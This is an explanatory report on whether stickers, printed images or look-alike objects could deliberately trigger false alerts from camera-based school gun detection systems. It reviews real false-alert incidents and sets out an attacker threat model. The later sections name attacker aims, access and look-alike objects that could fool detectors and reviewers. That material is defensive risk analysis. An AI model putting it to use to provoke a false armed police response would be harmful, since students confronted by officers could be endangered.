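# Adversarial Stickers and Printed Images That Trigger False Weapon Alerts: Assessing the Risk in Deployed Systems

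## How camera-based gun detection works, from image to police call

Camera-based gun detection software searches ordinary security camera footage for visible firearms and sends an alert when something resembles one. Buyers include American schools, hospitals, shops and places of worship. Omnilert and ZeroEyes are two of the better-known vendors. The software is mainly meant to give people more time to respond. If it detects a drawn gun in the car park, staff can lock doors and call the police before anyone fires.

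The same speed makes mistakes dangerous. A false alert, sent when no weapon is present, can bring armed officers to an unarmed person who doesn't know why they have come. In one accidental case, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a student and handcuffed him after a detection system mistook a bag of Doritos for a weapon, as Griffin (2025) reported in *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. An induced false alert is one caused on purpose, with a sticker, a printed picture or a harmless object. Whether anyone could cause one, and how far it would get, depends on the alert chain, the steps that lead from a camera image to a police response.

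### From the camera to a detection

A security camera sends compressed video over the network, and the software pulls still frames from it, typically a few each second. Each frame is a grid of pixels, stored as three numbers per pixel for the brightness of red, green and blue. The frames go to an object detector, a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a label and a score. Engineers train it on thousands of images in which people have marked the guns. It learns to associate certain arrangements of edges, shading and shape with the label "gun", so a harmless object with enough of the same arrangement will also score as a gun.

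In one common design, used by the early YOLO ("you only look once") detectors, the score is the product of two numbers. The box confidence estimates whether the box contains an object and how well it fits. The class probability estimates what kind of object it is, assuming there is one. Suppose a student walks past holding a dark phone, and the model draws a box around it with a confidence of 0.80. It gives the label "handgun" a probability of 0.75 and "phone" 0.20. The handgun score is then 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. If the detection threshold, the score above which the software treats a detection as real, is 0.50, the software treats the phone as a handgun. If the threshold is 0.70, it discards the detection and alerts no one. Some newer designs use a single number instead of two, but the software still compares it with a threshold.

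A box scored 0.60 ranks above one scored 0.40, but 0.60 does not mean a 60 percent chance that a gun is present. Unless the vendor has checked scores against outcomes on cameras like the school's, the score means little more than that ranking.

A single frame is weak evidence, so vendors add a confirmation step. Omnilert's *The Science Behind Visual AI Weapon Detection* describes a first detector that finds a human body and a second that searches close to that body for a handgun or long gun. The second detector also recognises phones, hand tools and office objects to rule them out. The software then follows the suspected gun over successive frames and analyses its position relative to the hand and arm.

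Confirmation across frames filters out most flicker, but it is a lot weaker against an object that resembles a gun for as long as it is in view. If a flicker of shadow had a 2 percent chance of passing in any one frame, and we treat frames as independent, which they are not, it would pass three in a row about 8 times in a million. An object that stays in the same hand, in the same light and at the same angle, tends to get the same wrong label repeatedly. Somebody trying to induce an alert would presumably bring an object of this kind.

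Omnilert's descriptions also leave it somewhat unclear how strict its rule is. The company writes that it checks whether the gun "is being held and moved", but a few lines earlier it writes that this kind of software can identify a firearm resting on a table. Omnilert's *AI Gun Detection Technology* describes software that searches for a body and a gun at the same time. A district that wants to know whether a picture on the wall of an empty corridor could raise an alert should ask Omnilert and then test it.

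### What the threshold trades away

A detector makes a false positive when it reports a gun that isn't there, and a false negative when it misses a gun in view. Two ratios summarise how often these errors happen. Precision is the share of reports that are correct (true positives divided by all positives), and recall is the share of guns that the detector finds (true positives divided by all guns present).

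Lowering the threshold lets through detections with lower confidence scores. Some of these are guns that were dim, distant or half hidden, so recall goes up, but many more are phones and umbrellas, so precision goes down. The invented figures below describe a test in which a gun comes into view 20 times among thousands of harmless clips.

| Threshold | Guns found (of 20) | False positives | Precision | Recall |
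|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12 | 4 | 75% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 17 | 51 | 25% | 85% |
| 0.30 | 19 | 171 | 10% | 95% |

The best choice of row depends on the consequences of a missed gun and of a false alert, and on how many alerts the reviewers can check carefully.

A working school is a much harder setting than this test because real guns hardly ever appear there. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education counted 9,500 cameras in Baltimore County's system, according to The Baltimore Banner's coverage of its November 2025 report. If the software took two frames a second from each camera over a seven-hour day, it would process about 479 million frames. A detector that erred once in ten million frames would still produce about 48 false positives a day, though fewer separate incidents, since errors come in runs. On nearly every day there would be no gun to find, so precision would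 be zero however good the model was.

The real figures follow the same pattern. According to Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96 percent of the objects that the software first flagged, and that fewer than 1 percent of the alerts sent on to the district required police notification. If the two figures cover the same alerts, fewer than one in 2,500 flagged objects did. Matthews rightly adds that the software was not necessarily just wrong about all the others, since some were replica weapons or objects that deserved a second look. An alert for a replica is still false, but a person could make the same mistake. Human reviewers can therefore also pass on a look-alike, meaning a harmless object, replica or picture that resembles a weapon to people as well as to software.

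The false positive rate also depends on where in the chain it is measured. The same system can have a very high rate at the detector, a moderate one at the district's desk and a very low one at the police station. A vendor's figure is of little use to a buyer who doesn't know which stage it describes.

### Distance, light and compression

All of this depends on the camera capturing enough of the object to judge. The usual measure is pixel density in pixels per foot, which is the width of the image in pixels divided by the width of the scene in feet at the object's distance. A camera with a 1,920-pixel-wide image and a 90-degree lens covers a strip 40 feet wide at a distance of 20 feet, which gives 48 pixels per foot. At 60 feet, the strip is 120 feet wide and the density falls to 16, so a handgun 7.5 inches long spans 10 pixels instead of 30.

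In *CCTV-Gun*, Yellapragada, Li and colleagues (2023) assembled 7,767 surveillance images from three collections. Handguns averaged 16 pixels in size in footage of real robberies and shootings, and 25 and 47 pixels in the two collections of acted scenes. They trained five object detectors and scored them by average precision, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall, with 100 as perfect. When trained and tested on the same collection, the detectors scored 87 to 92 on the acted scenes with 25-pixel guns and 43 to 57 on the real crimes.

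The models scored only 37 to 49 on the collection with the largest guns, so gun size is not the only factor that affects scores. That footage came from three cameras and also contained knives and shotguns, which the researchers counted as background. These objects may have caused the models to make errors.

In a harder test, Yellapragada and colleagues trained the same five designs on the two acted collections and ran them on the real crime footage without further training. The best scored 11.7 and the worst 3.7. These scores are not estimates for Omnilert or ZeroEyes, because none of the designs was a commercial product and the crime footage was far coarser than footage from a modern school camera. They are a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure that a vendor obtained on someone else's cameras.

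The vendors disagree about how to deal with this. Omnilert argues for training on footage from real security cameras and calls computer-generated and green-screen material inferior. ZeroEyes says in *World-Class Gun Detection Is Not a Checkbox* that it avoids training directly on customers' footage, because that would tie the model to particular cameras and places, and stages its own scenes instead. Both arguments are plausible, but neither company gives figures to support its argument.

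Low light and compression remove more detail. In a dim corridor, a camera either keeps its shutter open longer, which blurs anything moving, or amplifies the signal, which adds grain. Compression then discards fine detail to save bandwidth. A pistol may end up as a short dark bar at the end of an arm, and a phone may look much the same. Fine printed detail is lost too, which is one obstacle for adversarial patches, the printed patterns that researchers compute to make an image recogniser err. These limits are also at issue in a lawsuit over a missed gun. A student injured in the January 2025 shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville has sued Omnilert, and Matthews reports that the complaint argues the company did not adequately disclose limits of camera placement, lighting, distance and weapon visibility. No court has established those claims.

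### Who looks at the alert first

A person usually reviews the software's detections. The vendor ROC notes in *How AI Gun Detection Works* (2026) that some organisations want detections escalated automatically and immediately, while others send them to a trained operator first. This may be the most important setting in the installation for an induced false alert, because with automatic escalation an attacker has to fool only the software.

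Omnilert's own pages say that the customer chooses who looks at an alert first, although accounts differ on whether it is the company's staff or the school's. Omnilert offers a monitoring service that handles "initial verifications", and says that most customers welcome it. Others can use their own security team, an outside monitoring firm or a combination. Omnilert's chief executive, Dave Fraser, likewise said in *AI in School Security* (Igbonoba, 2025) that school officials could opt to monitor the alerts themselves instead of using the company's validators. Omnilert's *Verification & Escalation* says that alerts can reach a customer's security centre "verified or unverified", and its *What Is Visual Gun Detection?* says that an alert may go to a school principal as a text message. So the first person to see a flagged image could be an experienced professional or a principal who is busy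 with other work.

Baltimore County has two stages of review. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring staff review alerts first, followed by school security personnel, before a decision about the police. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes only the second stage, in which trained staff in the district's Department of School Safety validate or cancel each alert and notify the county police if they validate it. Yet the district allocated $560,000 a year for Omnilert's monitoring, according to the inspector general's findings, and this monitoring removed 96 percent of flagged objects before they needed the district's attention. The update is consistent with Matthews's order if its account starts when an alert reaches the district.

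Other administrators and staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, in the district's words "for awareness purposes". They are not reviewers, but if one of them acts on an alert without noticing its cancellation, a phone call can restart the process leading to a police call after the reviewers have stopped it.

Omnilert's reviewers get a full frame, an enlarged view of the suspected gun and a short video clip. The clip matters because a still image of a hand and a dark shape may be impossible to judge, while a few seconds of video can easily show that someone is eating from a packet. According to Omnilert's *Professional Monitoring*, reviewers confirm a threat with one tap or click, which can call the police, lock doors, sound alarms and notify people on the site. This design is sensible for a real attack, but one mistaken click can trigger all of these responses at once.

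ZeroEyes says its own operations centre in the United States, which employs many military veterans and former police officers, reviews every alert before any notification goes out. The company advertises that notification can follow verification in as little as three to five seconds, but this figure doesn't show how long the reviewer spends looking. It can then send details directly to local 911 agencies through RapidSOS, an emergency-data platform. On one version of its page, the company claims that human review "ensures zero false positives"; on the newer version, it claims more credibly that review "minimizes" them. VOLT AI, a smaller Maryland firm, also has its own validators check alerts first, and they watch a few seconds of video from before and after the flagged moment.

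The last step is dispatch, where a 911 call-taker turns the notification into an instruction to officers, who may have only the dispatcher's words to go on and not the image that triggered the alert.

### Scanners and radio sensors are different machines

Camera-based gun detection differs from walk-through scanners, although news coverage often calls both "AI weapons detectors." The scanners stand at an entrance and sense metal on people who pass between their pillars. In *Hempfield Area moves forward with weapons detector trial at high school*, Maruca describes one such scanner, OpenGate, from the Ohio company CEIA USA, which lets students keep their backpacks on. Walk-through scanners can find a concealed gun, which a camera cannot, but they cover only the doorway, a limit that Omnilert (2024) stresses in its sales slides. Many schools use both kinds of system; Baltimore County has OpenGate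 and Omnilert.

A third type of detector uses radio signals instead of cameras. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania joined a pilot of Wi-AI, a system from the Pittsburgh company CurvePoint, which expected 15 school districts to take part, according to Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*. Small sensors near the entrances measure how people and the things they carry disturb Wi-Fi signals, and software searches for patterns associated with a concealed weapon. According to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026), the system confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The school had hoped for 95 percent accuracy, but its superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the result was nowhere near that. CurvePoint's chief executive replied that Hempfield had been a test site, not an operational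 deployment, and blamed "environmental challenges". The school switched the system off, will get its money back and still uses its OpenGate scanner.

TechSpot mentions the Baltimore County student in the same article, but the two failures have different physical causes. A metal bottle can disturb a radio signal much as a gun does, whereas ink on paper hardly affects radio signals or metal detectors. A printed pattern therefore affects only cameras and the people who look at their images.

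## What past false alerts show about where errors are caught or missed

Gun detection software has brought armed police to several American schools where nobody had a gun. As far as the public record shows, these false alerts were all accidents. But an alert deliberately triggered with a sticker or printed picture would go through the same chain of reviewers, principals and dispatchers, who would see the same kind of image and have no more time to judge it.

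The cases are a skewed sample, because journalists hear about an alert when officers arrive or a school locks down, and seldom about one that a reviewer dismissed in a few seconds. A district can use them to learn how the process for handling alerts fails, but not to estimate how often it fails.

### Kenwood High School, minute by minute

The best documented case, in Baltimore County, began with a bag of Doritos. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School, was waiting outside with three football teammates for a ride home after practice.

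According to Baltimore County Public Schools, Omnilert issued an alert for review at 7:04 p.m. The district's executive director of school safety, its school safety manager, and the Maryland Safe Schools Facilitator from the county police department reviewed the alert between 7:05 and 7:06 and cancelled it. Human review had caught the error, but the incident continued after the cancellation.

At 7:17, Kenwood's principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, without knowing that the safety office had already cancelled it. School was over for the day, so the resource officer called the local precinct. The first officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

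*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) recounts what happened next as the students describe it in a later lawsuit. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. The officers ordered all four to their knees, handcuffed and searched them, and went through the backpacks of Allen's three friends. They found no weapon.

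By 7:17 the alert was 13 minutes old. A warning about a drawn gun is most useful in the first minute or two, and after 13 quiet minutes this one was probably false. Its age alone was a reason to check its status before police set off.

The report also became more definite as it was passed along. Omnilert had sent out a picture of an object that might be a gun, but the officers were responding to a suspicious person with a weapon. That sounds like a witness account, although no witness had seen a gun. Meanwhile, one of the three people who had cancelled the alert worked with the same police department, so part of the department knew there was no threat while another part was sending officers.

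An alert triggered by an adversarial sticker or printed image could have led to a police response in the same way. Three reviewers could have recognized it as false within two minutes, and police would still have come if one other recipient had believed it.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several people complained about the system. Some called it ineffective, and some said it targeted students of colour. The office sent its findings to the superintendent in November 2025. According to The Banner's account of the findings, 15 people received the Kenwood notification, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

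That is a lot of people who could restart a cancelled alert. Suppose that each of 15 recipients has a 2 percent chance of missing a cancellation and calling for help, and that they act independently. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26 percent. The 2 percent is invented, but at any such rate, each additional recipient who can set off a response alone makes a false response more likely. Adding reviewers who must each approve an alert before it moves on has the opposite effect.

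The investigators also worked out how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The investigators wrote that someone enlarging the picture on a phone to inspect the hand may not notice the cancellation text. The principal described watching the video, trying to contact safety staff and speaking with police, who said officers had cleared the grounds, before noticing the cancellation.

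This mistake is more forgivable than the timeline alone suggests. The principal was examining the evidence closely, as one would want, and apparently did try to reach the right office. But the principal was viewing the evidence on the same small screen where the correction should have appeared.

The investigators were told that administrators, principals and assistant principals had received in-person training before the district switched Omnilert on, but they could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs. They found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and had given no individual training. It is therefore unclear whether the principal ignored the protocol or had never properly learned it.

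WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports that the district loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, so cancelling an alert in Omnilert's software does not recall officers already sent.

The inspector general recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators that November and that the findings affirmed its internal review. Julian Jones, the county councilman who had asked for a review, said the school system and the police had shown him examples in which Omnilert helped to prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement that includes his remark doesn't describe any of them.

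The inspector general concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" in flagging Allen, who is Black. According to The Banner, this is because the software looks only at a moving object and does not consider a person's race or gender. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, disagrees. He told WMAR he thinks the system would raise a false alert for a Black person walking a dog on school grounds but not for a white woman doing the same. He also questioned, in The Banner, whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if Allen and his teammates had been white.

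The inspector general's reason does not fully answer Davis's claim about the software, because a detector that never receives a person's race as an input can still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people. Its training images may have included too few of them, or a dark object may blend into a dark hand in poor light. Comparing false alert rates between groups could settle the matter, but neither The Banner nor WMAR mentions such a comparison. No finding about the software can resolve Davis's doubt about the principal, which is about a person's judgement. The public accounts contain no direct evidence that bias affected either decision, but they don't rule it out.

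### Light on the bag, or the position of the hand

People who saw the image disagreed about why the software reported a gun. An Omnilert spokesperson blamed the lighting on the Doritos bag and other problems with the image, according to The Banner. The inspector general's office wrote that Omnilert "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" and that the student's hand movement, including its position and angle, triggered the alert. Investigators described an "unidentified item that extended slightly beyond the fingers", held at a slight angle near the hip or pocket.

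Allen did not think the picture looked like a gun when police showed it to him. "It was two hands and one finger out," he told the television station WBAL, as quoted in BABL AI's *AI Gun Detection System Mistakes Student's Bag of Chips for Weapon*.

These explanations are compatible. According to Matthews's summary, the inspector general attributed the alert to the hand movements, the object's position and how it reflected light, taken together. A crumpled foil bag can shine like metal, and something protruding from a fist can look like a barrel.

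If an unusual reflection was the main cause of the false alert at Kenwood, the error may not recur until the same light falls on the same sort of packet. If the hand was the main cause, many small objects could trigger the same error, and training the software on more snack packets would not help much. Omnilert's confirmation step uses the hand partly to reject harmless objects, but at Kenwood the hand seems to have made the object look more like a gun. A single incident can't separate the two causes, but an engineer could do so by filming the same bag in different grips and under different lights.

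### The students' lawsuit

On 17 November 2026, Allen and his teammates Yui-Osa Ogbeide, Devon Thompson Jr. and Keith Winfield III sued Omnilert, Baltimore County, its school board, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a civil rights organisation that helps represent the students, announced the suit in *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

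The students allege a human failure that the district's timeline does not include. According to the Lawyers' Committee's case page, *Omnilert*, the company's own reviewers looked at the alert first, missed the error and forwarded it to school and police officials. If so, two groups of people judged the same image within minutes of each other and reached opposite conclusions. Matthews reports that Omnilert has maintained its system worked as designed by detecting a possible threat and forwarding it for human review. This defends the software better than it defends the monitoring staff, whose job was to stop images like this one.

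The students also allege that the software gave a 90 percent probability that a gun was present. If this was the detector's score, it doesn't necessarily mean there was a 90 percent chance of a gun, but anyone who saw "90%" beside an enlarged picture of a hand would naturally take it as near certainty.

The students are harsher on the principal than the inspector general is. They allege that she opened the alert more than ten minutes after it was cancelled, took a screenshot and sent it to the resource officer without checking that the alert was still active. A screenshot is a particularly bad way to pass on an alert because it cannot show a later change of status. The resource officer then forwarded it to the police.

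Simpson reports that, by the students' account, the responding officers had not seen the cancellation either. At least one officer knew where the report had come from, since he said after the search, "It's the Omnilert," but it isn't clear when he learned this. An officer who knows beforehand that a software alert is the only evidence has reason to look at the people in front of him before pointing a gun at them.

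Another officer thanked the students for not running and said that running would have been "a real problem". Nobody was shot at Kenwood, partly because four frightened teenagers kept still. Someone who triggered an alert as a prank would have no control over whether the people police confronted did the same.

The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert, or a comparable system, until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian, Omnilert said it was reviewing the suit and was "truly sorry for the fear they and their families experienced". A county spokesperson said the district could not comment on pending litigation.

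### A clarinet at Lawton Chiles Middle School

At Kenwood, the reviewers who could cancel the alert judged the image correctly. Seven weeks later in Oviedo, Florida, the reviewers passed the image on, and their employer still thinks that was the right decision.

On 9 December 2025, ZeroEyes flagged a figure in a corridor of Lawton Chiles Middle School. The Washington Post's *A school locked down after AI flagged a gun* (2025) quotes the police report, which says officers were looking for a man in camouflage with a suspected weapon held "in the position of a shouldered rifle". The school locked down, and an officer searched classrooms but found neither the man nor any commotion.

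Dispatchers then told the officer that, on closer review, the rifle might be a band instrument. He went to the band room, where students were hiding, and found a boy with a clarinet. The boy was dressed as a military character from the film *Red One* for a Christmas-themed dress-up day. WKMG's *Why AI, and a student with a clarinet* adds that he was wearing a tactical vest, which the school left out of its message to parents.

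A clarinet is a long, dark tube that looks much more like a gun than a bag of Doritos does, and a person in a vest and camouflage holding one to his shoulder would worry many people. ZeroEyes defends the decision on those grounds. "We don't think we made an error, nor does the school," its co-founder, Sam Alaimo, told The Washington Post. He said it was better to dispatch police than not, and that school and police leaders want an alert "if you have a fraction of a doubt". The superintendent also told a parent that the system had worked as intended.

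The defence has some merit. If missing a gunman were 100 times as bad as sending police to a school for nothing, dispatching them would minimise expected harm whenever the chance of a real gun was above about 1 percent. A reviewer with a few seconds to judge a picture of a shouldered tube might well put the chance higher than that.

However, the answer depends heavily on what happens in the 100 responses made "for nothing". As Kenwood showed, police can end up pointing guns at children. Each false response may also weaken the next real one. Amanda Klinger of the Educator's School Safety Network told The Washington Post that such reports risk "alarm fatigue". A low bar also helps anyone who wants to cause a false alert on purpose, because under a 1 percent rule they only have to make the reviewer suspect slightly that a gun is present.

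Alaimo's position also affects what a vendor counts as a mistake. The clarinet alert was false for this report's purposes because there was no weapon. If ZeroEyes regards it as a correct decision, the error count it gives a district may leave that alert out.

The reviewer might have stopped the alert if they had known about the dress-up day. Alaimo described the company's reviewers as "very good at identifying guns", but at Lawton Chiles it would have been more useful to know the school calendar. A member of staff looking at the same picture might have recognised the boy, the costume or the clarinet.

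The correction was also communicated better than at Kenwood. It came too late to prevent the lockdown, but dispatchers relayed it to the officer before he found the student. The officer questioned him, and police took no further action.

Of these cases, Lawton Chiles comes closest to a deliberate attempt to trigger an alert, though not very close. The principal, Melissa Laudani, asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon", which implies that the boy was posing. He told the officer he didn't know that the way he was holding the clarinet would trigger an alert. Even if he was playing soldiers, that is different from trying to summon the police. *Incident 1312* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of failures involving AI, is labelled "unintentional", though an automatic classifier assigned the label.

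### Parkville, and a shadow at Brazoswood

A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, also in Baltimore County. WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports that officers moved students elsewhere on a Friday evening while they searched the building. They found no weapon, and activities resumed. Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025) also reports that police found no threat.

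WMAR does not identify the object the software flagged or who decided to involve the police. Under the district's protocol, safety staff contact the police only after validating an alert. Either they validated this one, or it reached the police another way, as at Kenwood. These would be quite different failures, and a district trying to learn from Parkville would need to know which one occurred.

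The Brazoswood case is older but more instructive about the risk from printed pictures. In October 2023, Brazoswood High School in Clute, Texas, went into lockdown while parents were dropping off their children. According to Click2Houston's *Brazoswood High School false active shooter lockdown prompts concerns* (2023), ZeroEyes's software picked up an image of a student outside the building, the company's staff relayed it to school officials, and the school decided to lock down. One father said his daughter had texted him that she was hiding.

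Both the software and the company's reviewers treated a flat shadow in the background as a possible rifle, though the student had no object in hand. David Riedman, who founded the K-12 School Shooting Database, reproduces the image in *Why AI fails with image classification and computer vision*. He explains that the shadow was on a drainage ditch and happened to line up with the student walking past when seen from the camera's position.

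Of these accidents, this one is the closest to a printed image, and it suggests that flat pictures shouldn't be dismissed just because a gun is a solid object. It is limited evidence, though, because the alignment held only from the camera's viewpoint and, presumably, only for a moment. A reviewer who watched a few seconds of the person walking on would probably have seen the "rifle" stay behind on the ground.

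Riedman argues that adding a human reviewer doesn't solve this problem. He writes that someone who regularly watched that camera would know the ditch was there, whereas a reviewer who receives the image because software flagged it is "psychologically primed" to see a gun. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union made a similar point about Lawton Chiles, telling The Washington Post that someone who receives a computer alert about a gun, when seconds may be critical, will err on the side of calling the object a weapon. Riedman is not a neutral observer of ZeroEyes, which employed him briefly in 2023 and then terminated him. His argument fits Brazoswood and Lawton Chiles well but Kenwood less well, since three reviewers there looked at a flagged image and cancelled the alert almost at once. Priming may influence reviewers without determining their decision, and familiarity with the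 site may weaken its effect.

### The gun that the software missed at Antioch

The shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville is the main argument for caution if a district wants to make its system much harder to trigger after false alerts over clarinets and shadows.

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante in the cafeteria at Antioch High School. He injured another student and then killed himself. The school's Omnilert software did not detect his gun. Omnilert's chief executive attributed this to the shooter's location and his proximity to the cameras, according to GZERO Media. The Washington Post, citing CNN, reported that he was too far from the cameras. The system did activate later, apparently when police arrived with their guns.

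"There is not one system that is 100% going to capture everything," said Adrienne Battle, the director of Nashville's public schools. This is true of any detector, but it doesn't tell a buyer how much of a building the cameras cover. Whether such limits were disclosed is at issue in the injured student's lawsuit, which also names the company that installed and maintained the system.

When the software reports a gun that isn't there, a reviewer, a principal, a dispatcher and an officer can each still notice the mistake. But they have no alert to examine if the software misses a gun, so the school then depends on somebody seeing the gun or hearing a shot.

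This gives vendors a reason to let the software flag too much and rely on people to reject the false alerts. That design is reasonable if those people catch most of the errors and their corrections reach everyone who has seen the alert. Past false alerts suggest that districts have too readily assumed both conditions hold.

The table covers all five cases. Its last column benefits from hindsight, and the people involved had much less time to think.

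| Case | What triggered the alert | Which stage failed | Which stage could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood, October 2025 | A Doritos bag, with the position of the hand and probably reflected light | The detector; Omnilert's review, according to the lawsuit; and notification, because the principal missed the cancellation | District review did cancel it. The resource officer or precinct could then have checked its status before sending officers |
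| Lawton Chiles, December 2025 | A clarinet held like a rifle by a student in military costume | The detector and ZeroEyes's review, though the company denies any error | A check by school staff who knew about the dress-up day |
| Parkville, autumn 2025 | Not identified in WMAR's report | The detector, and either district review or the rule that police wait for it | District review, if staff saw the alert before the police acted |
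| Brazoswood, October 2023 | A shadow on a drainage ditch, in line with a person walking | The detector, ZeroEyes's review and the school's decision to lock down | A look at the moving video by someone who knew the site |
| Antioch, January 2025 | Nothing: the software missed a real gun | Camera coverage and the detector | No later stage of the chain, since no alert reached it |

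## Who might cause a false alert on purpose, and with what

A bag of Doritos, a clarinet and a shadow have all triggered false alerts from gun detection software by accident. Someone trying to trigger one could presumably do at least as well. As of December 2026, though, no public record shows anyone deliberately setting off a school gun detector with a sticker or printed picture. A district therefore has to judge the risk from accidents, hoax telephone calls and experiments on other systems, and it should first write down exactly what it is worried about.

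### Writing the threat down

To be specific enough to test, a threat description should name a person, an aim, the person's access to the system, the means, and the stages of the alert chain that would have to fail. "Someone could fool the cameras with a sticker" is too vague. Suppose instead that a student wants an exam called off. He can walk past the cameras but has no login, and he owns a toy pistol. For his plan to work, the detector must flag the toy, and the vendor's reviewer and the district's safety office must both mistake it for a real gun. If he only wants to pester the reviewers, only the detector has to fail, and a second human check would not stop him.

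*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST as AI 100-2, divides an attacker's objectives into three. An integrity violation makes a system produce the wrong output that the attacker wants, an availability breakdown stops other people getting timely and reliable use of the system, and a privacy compromise leaks information from it. Deliberately causing a false alert is an integrity violation by "evasion", which means altering the input to a trained model without interfering with its training. The term is awkward here because it suggests avoiding detection, while this attacker wants to be noticed.

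The taxonomy also lists what an attacker might control, including the training data, the model and the source code. A student in a corridor controls only the scene in front of the camera. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes this limited control as the more realistic assumption for attacks in general.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows its internal workings, while a black-box attacker doesn't but may be able to submit images and see the answers. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 such queries. That is practical in a laboratory but not in a corridor, where a student sees no score and learns that the software flagged him only if somebody acts on the alert. The term "grey-box" in a vendor's test report can be ambiguous,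 because Vassilev and colleagues use it for partial knowledge of the target, while Guesmi and colleagues use it for transfer, where a pattern computed on one model also works on another.

The need for physical access rules out more people than one might expect. Analysts cited in the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports* judged that an online group called Purgatory very likely made false emergency reports about at least 10 American universities over five days in August 2025. A group like that can call any campus in the country, but it would need a local helper to put anything in front of a camera.

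Insiders who can log in to an alert system don't need a sticker to cause a false alert. In August 2026, police in Louisiana arrested a substitute teacher who had allegedly used the school district's emergency system to send false active-shooter alerts at five schools, according to the Caddo Parish Sheriff's Office's *Substitute Teacher Arrested After False Active Shooter Alerts* (2026). A sheriff's corporal told the Louisiana Radio Network that the teacher sent the alerts through an app and may have wanted revenge because the district had stopped calling her for work.

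A technically able student might not need one either. Brookings' *AI surveillance in schools raises safety and equity concerns* describes how a student broke into the software of a listening device in his school and could then create fake gunshot alerts. The device's maker, Motorola, fixed the hole with an update, but a detector's tendency to mistake one object for another can't be fixed as completely that way.

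The people most likely to use an object or a print are therefore those on site without special access, who at a school are mostly students.

### Four aims, and how much of the chain each needs

An attacker who wants to disrupt a school day needs to cause a lockdown, and the reviewers and whoever at the school can order one only have to believe the alert for a few minutes. The attacker succeeds even if the mistake is discovered within the hour. Lawton Chiles and Brazoswood both locked down over harmless images.

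Directing police at a particular person is harder and much more dangerous. Either the image has to pass every check, or the alert has to reach police anyway, as the cancelled Kenwood alert did. Officers also have to arrive while the person is still there.

An attacker who wants to wear down the reviewers needs to fool only the detector, provided it is fooled often. Each false alert is an integrity violation, but many of them together work more like an availability breakdown, because an image of a real gun would wait in the same queue for the same tired reviewers. The availability attacks that Vassilev and colleagues list all act on the model, by corrupting its training or making it waste computing time, so a vendor that follows their taxonomy strictly could easily leave its own reviewers out of the assessment. The obvious remedy for a camera that keeps sending false alerts is to raise its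 threshold or mute it, which also makes it more likely to miss a gun.

A single embarrassing alert may be enough to discredit the system if it becomes public. After the clarinet incident, a parent, Kylee Ciullo, told WKMG that people were joking that "if someone has a tuba, everything's going to stop", and that she was already seeing articles asking why the district paid for ZeroEyes. Ciullo thought the system had done its job. If an accident can weaken a district's confidence in this way, an opponent of the cameras could hope to do the same deliberately, and might not think of it as an attack.

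### Look-alikes

The easiest way to cause a false alert on purpose is with an object that looks like a weapon. Igbonoba reported that the Robinson school district in Texas, which uses VOLT AI, has received alerts for a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and the dummy rifle that colour guard performers spin alongside a marching band. Nothing suggests that anyone meant to cause these alerts. VOLT's human validators review detections first, so they presumably also thought at least some of these objects might be weapons. Igbonoba gives no count, so the report doesn't show how often such objects cause alerts.

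A good replica gun can cause an emergency without any software. In August 2025, a student in Fresno, California, pointed a replica handgun at staff in an elementary school office, which led to a lockdown and a 30-minute standoff with police (Riedman, *Missing school shootings in the FBI's 2025 Active Shooter report*). It would be unreasonable to expect a detector to tell a replica from a real gun on a corridor camera when people in the same room cannot.

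One useful measurement of how detectors respond to objects built to resemble guns comes from airport-style X-ray scanning. Gaus, Bhowmik and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Transferability and Adversarial Discrimination of Convolutional Neural Networks*, packed L-shaped pieces of metal into bags and took 200 images of them, along with 200 of real weapons. They tested three detector designs in two sizes each. The detectors' false positive rates were 0.36 percent or lower on the image collections used for training, but roughly 5 to 21 percent on the metal imitations. Some of that rise may be due to the scanner, which was a different make from those used for the training images.

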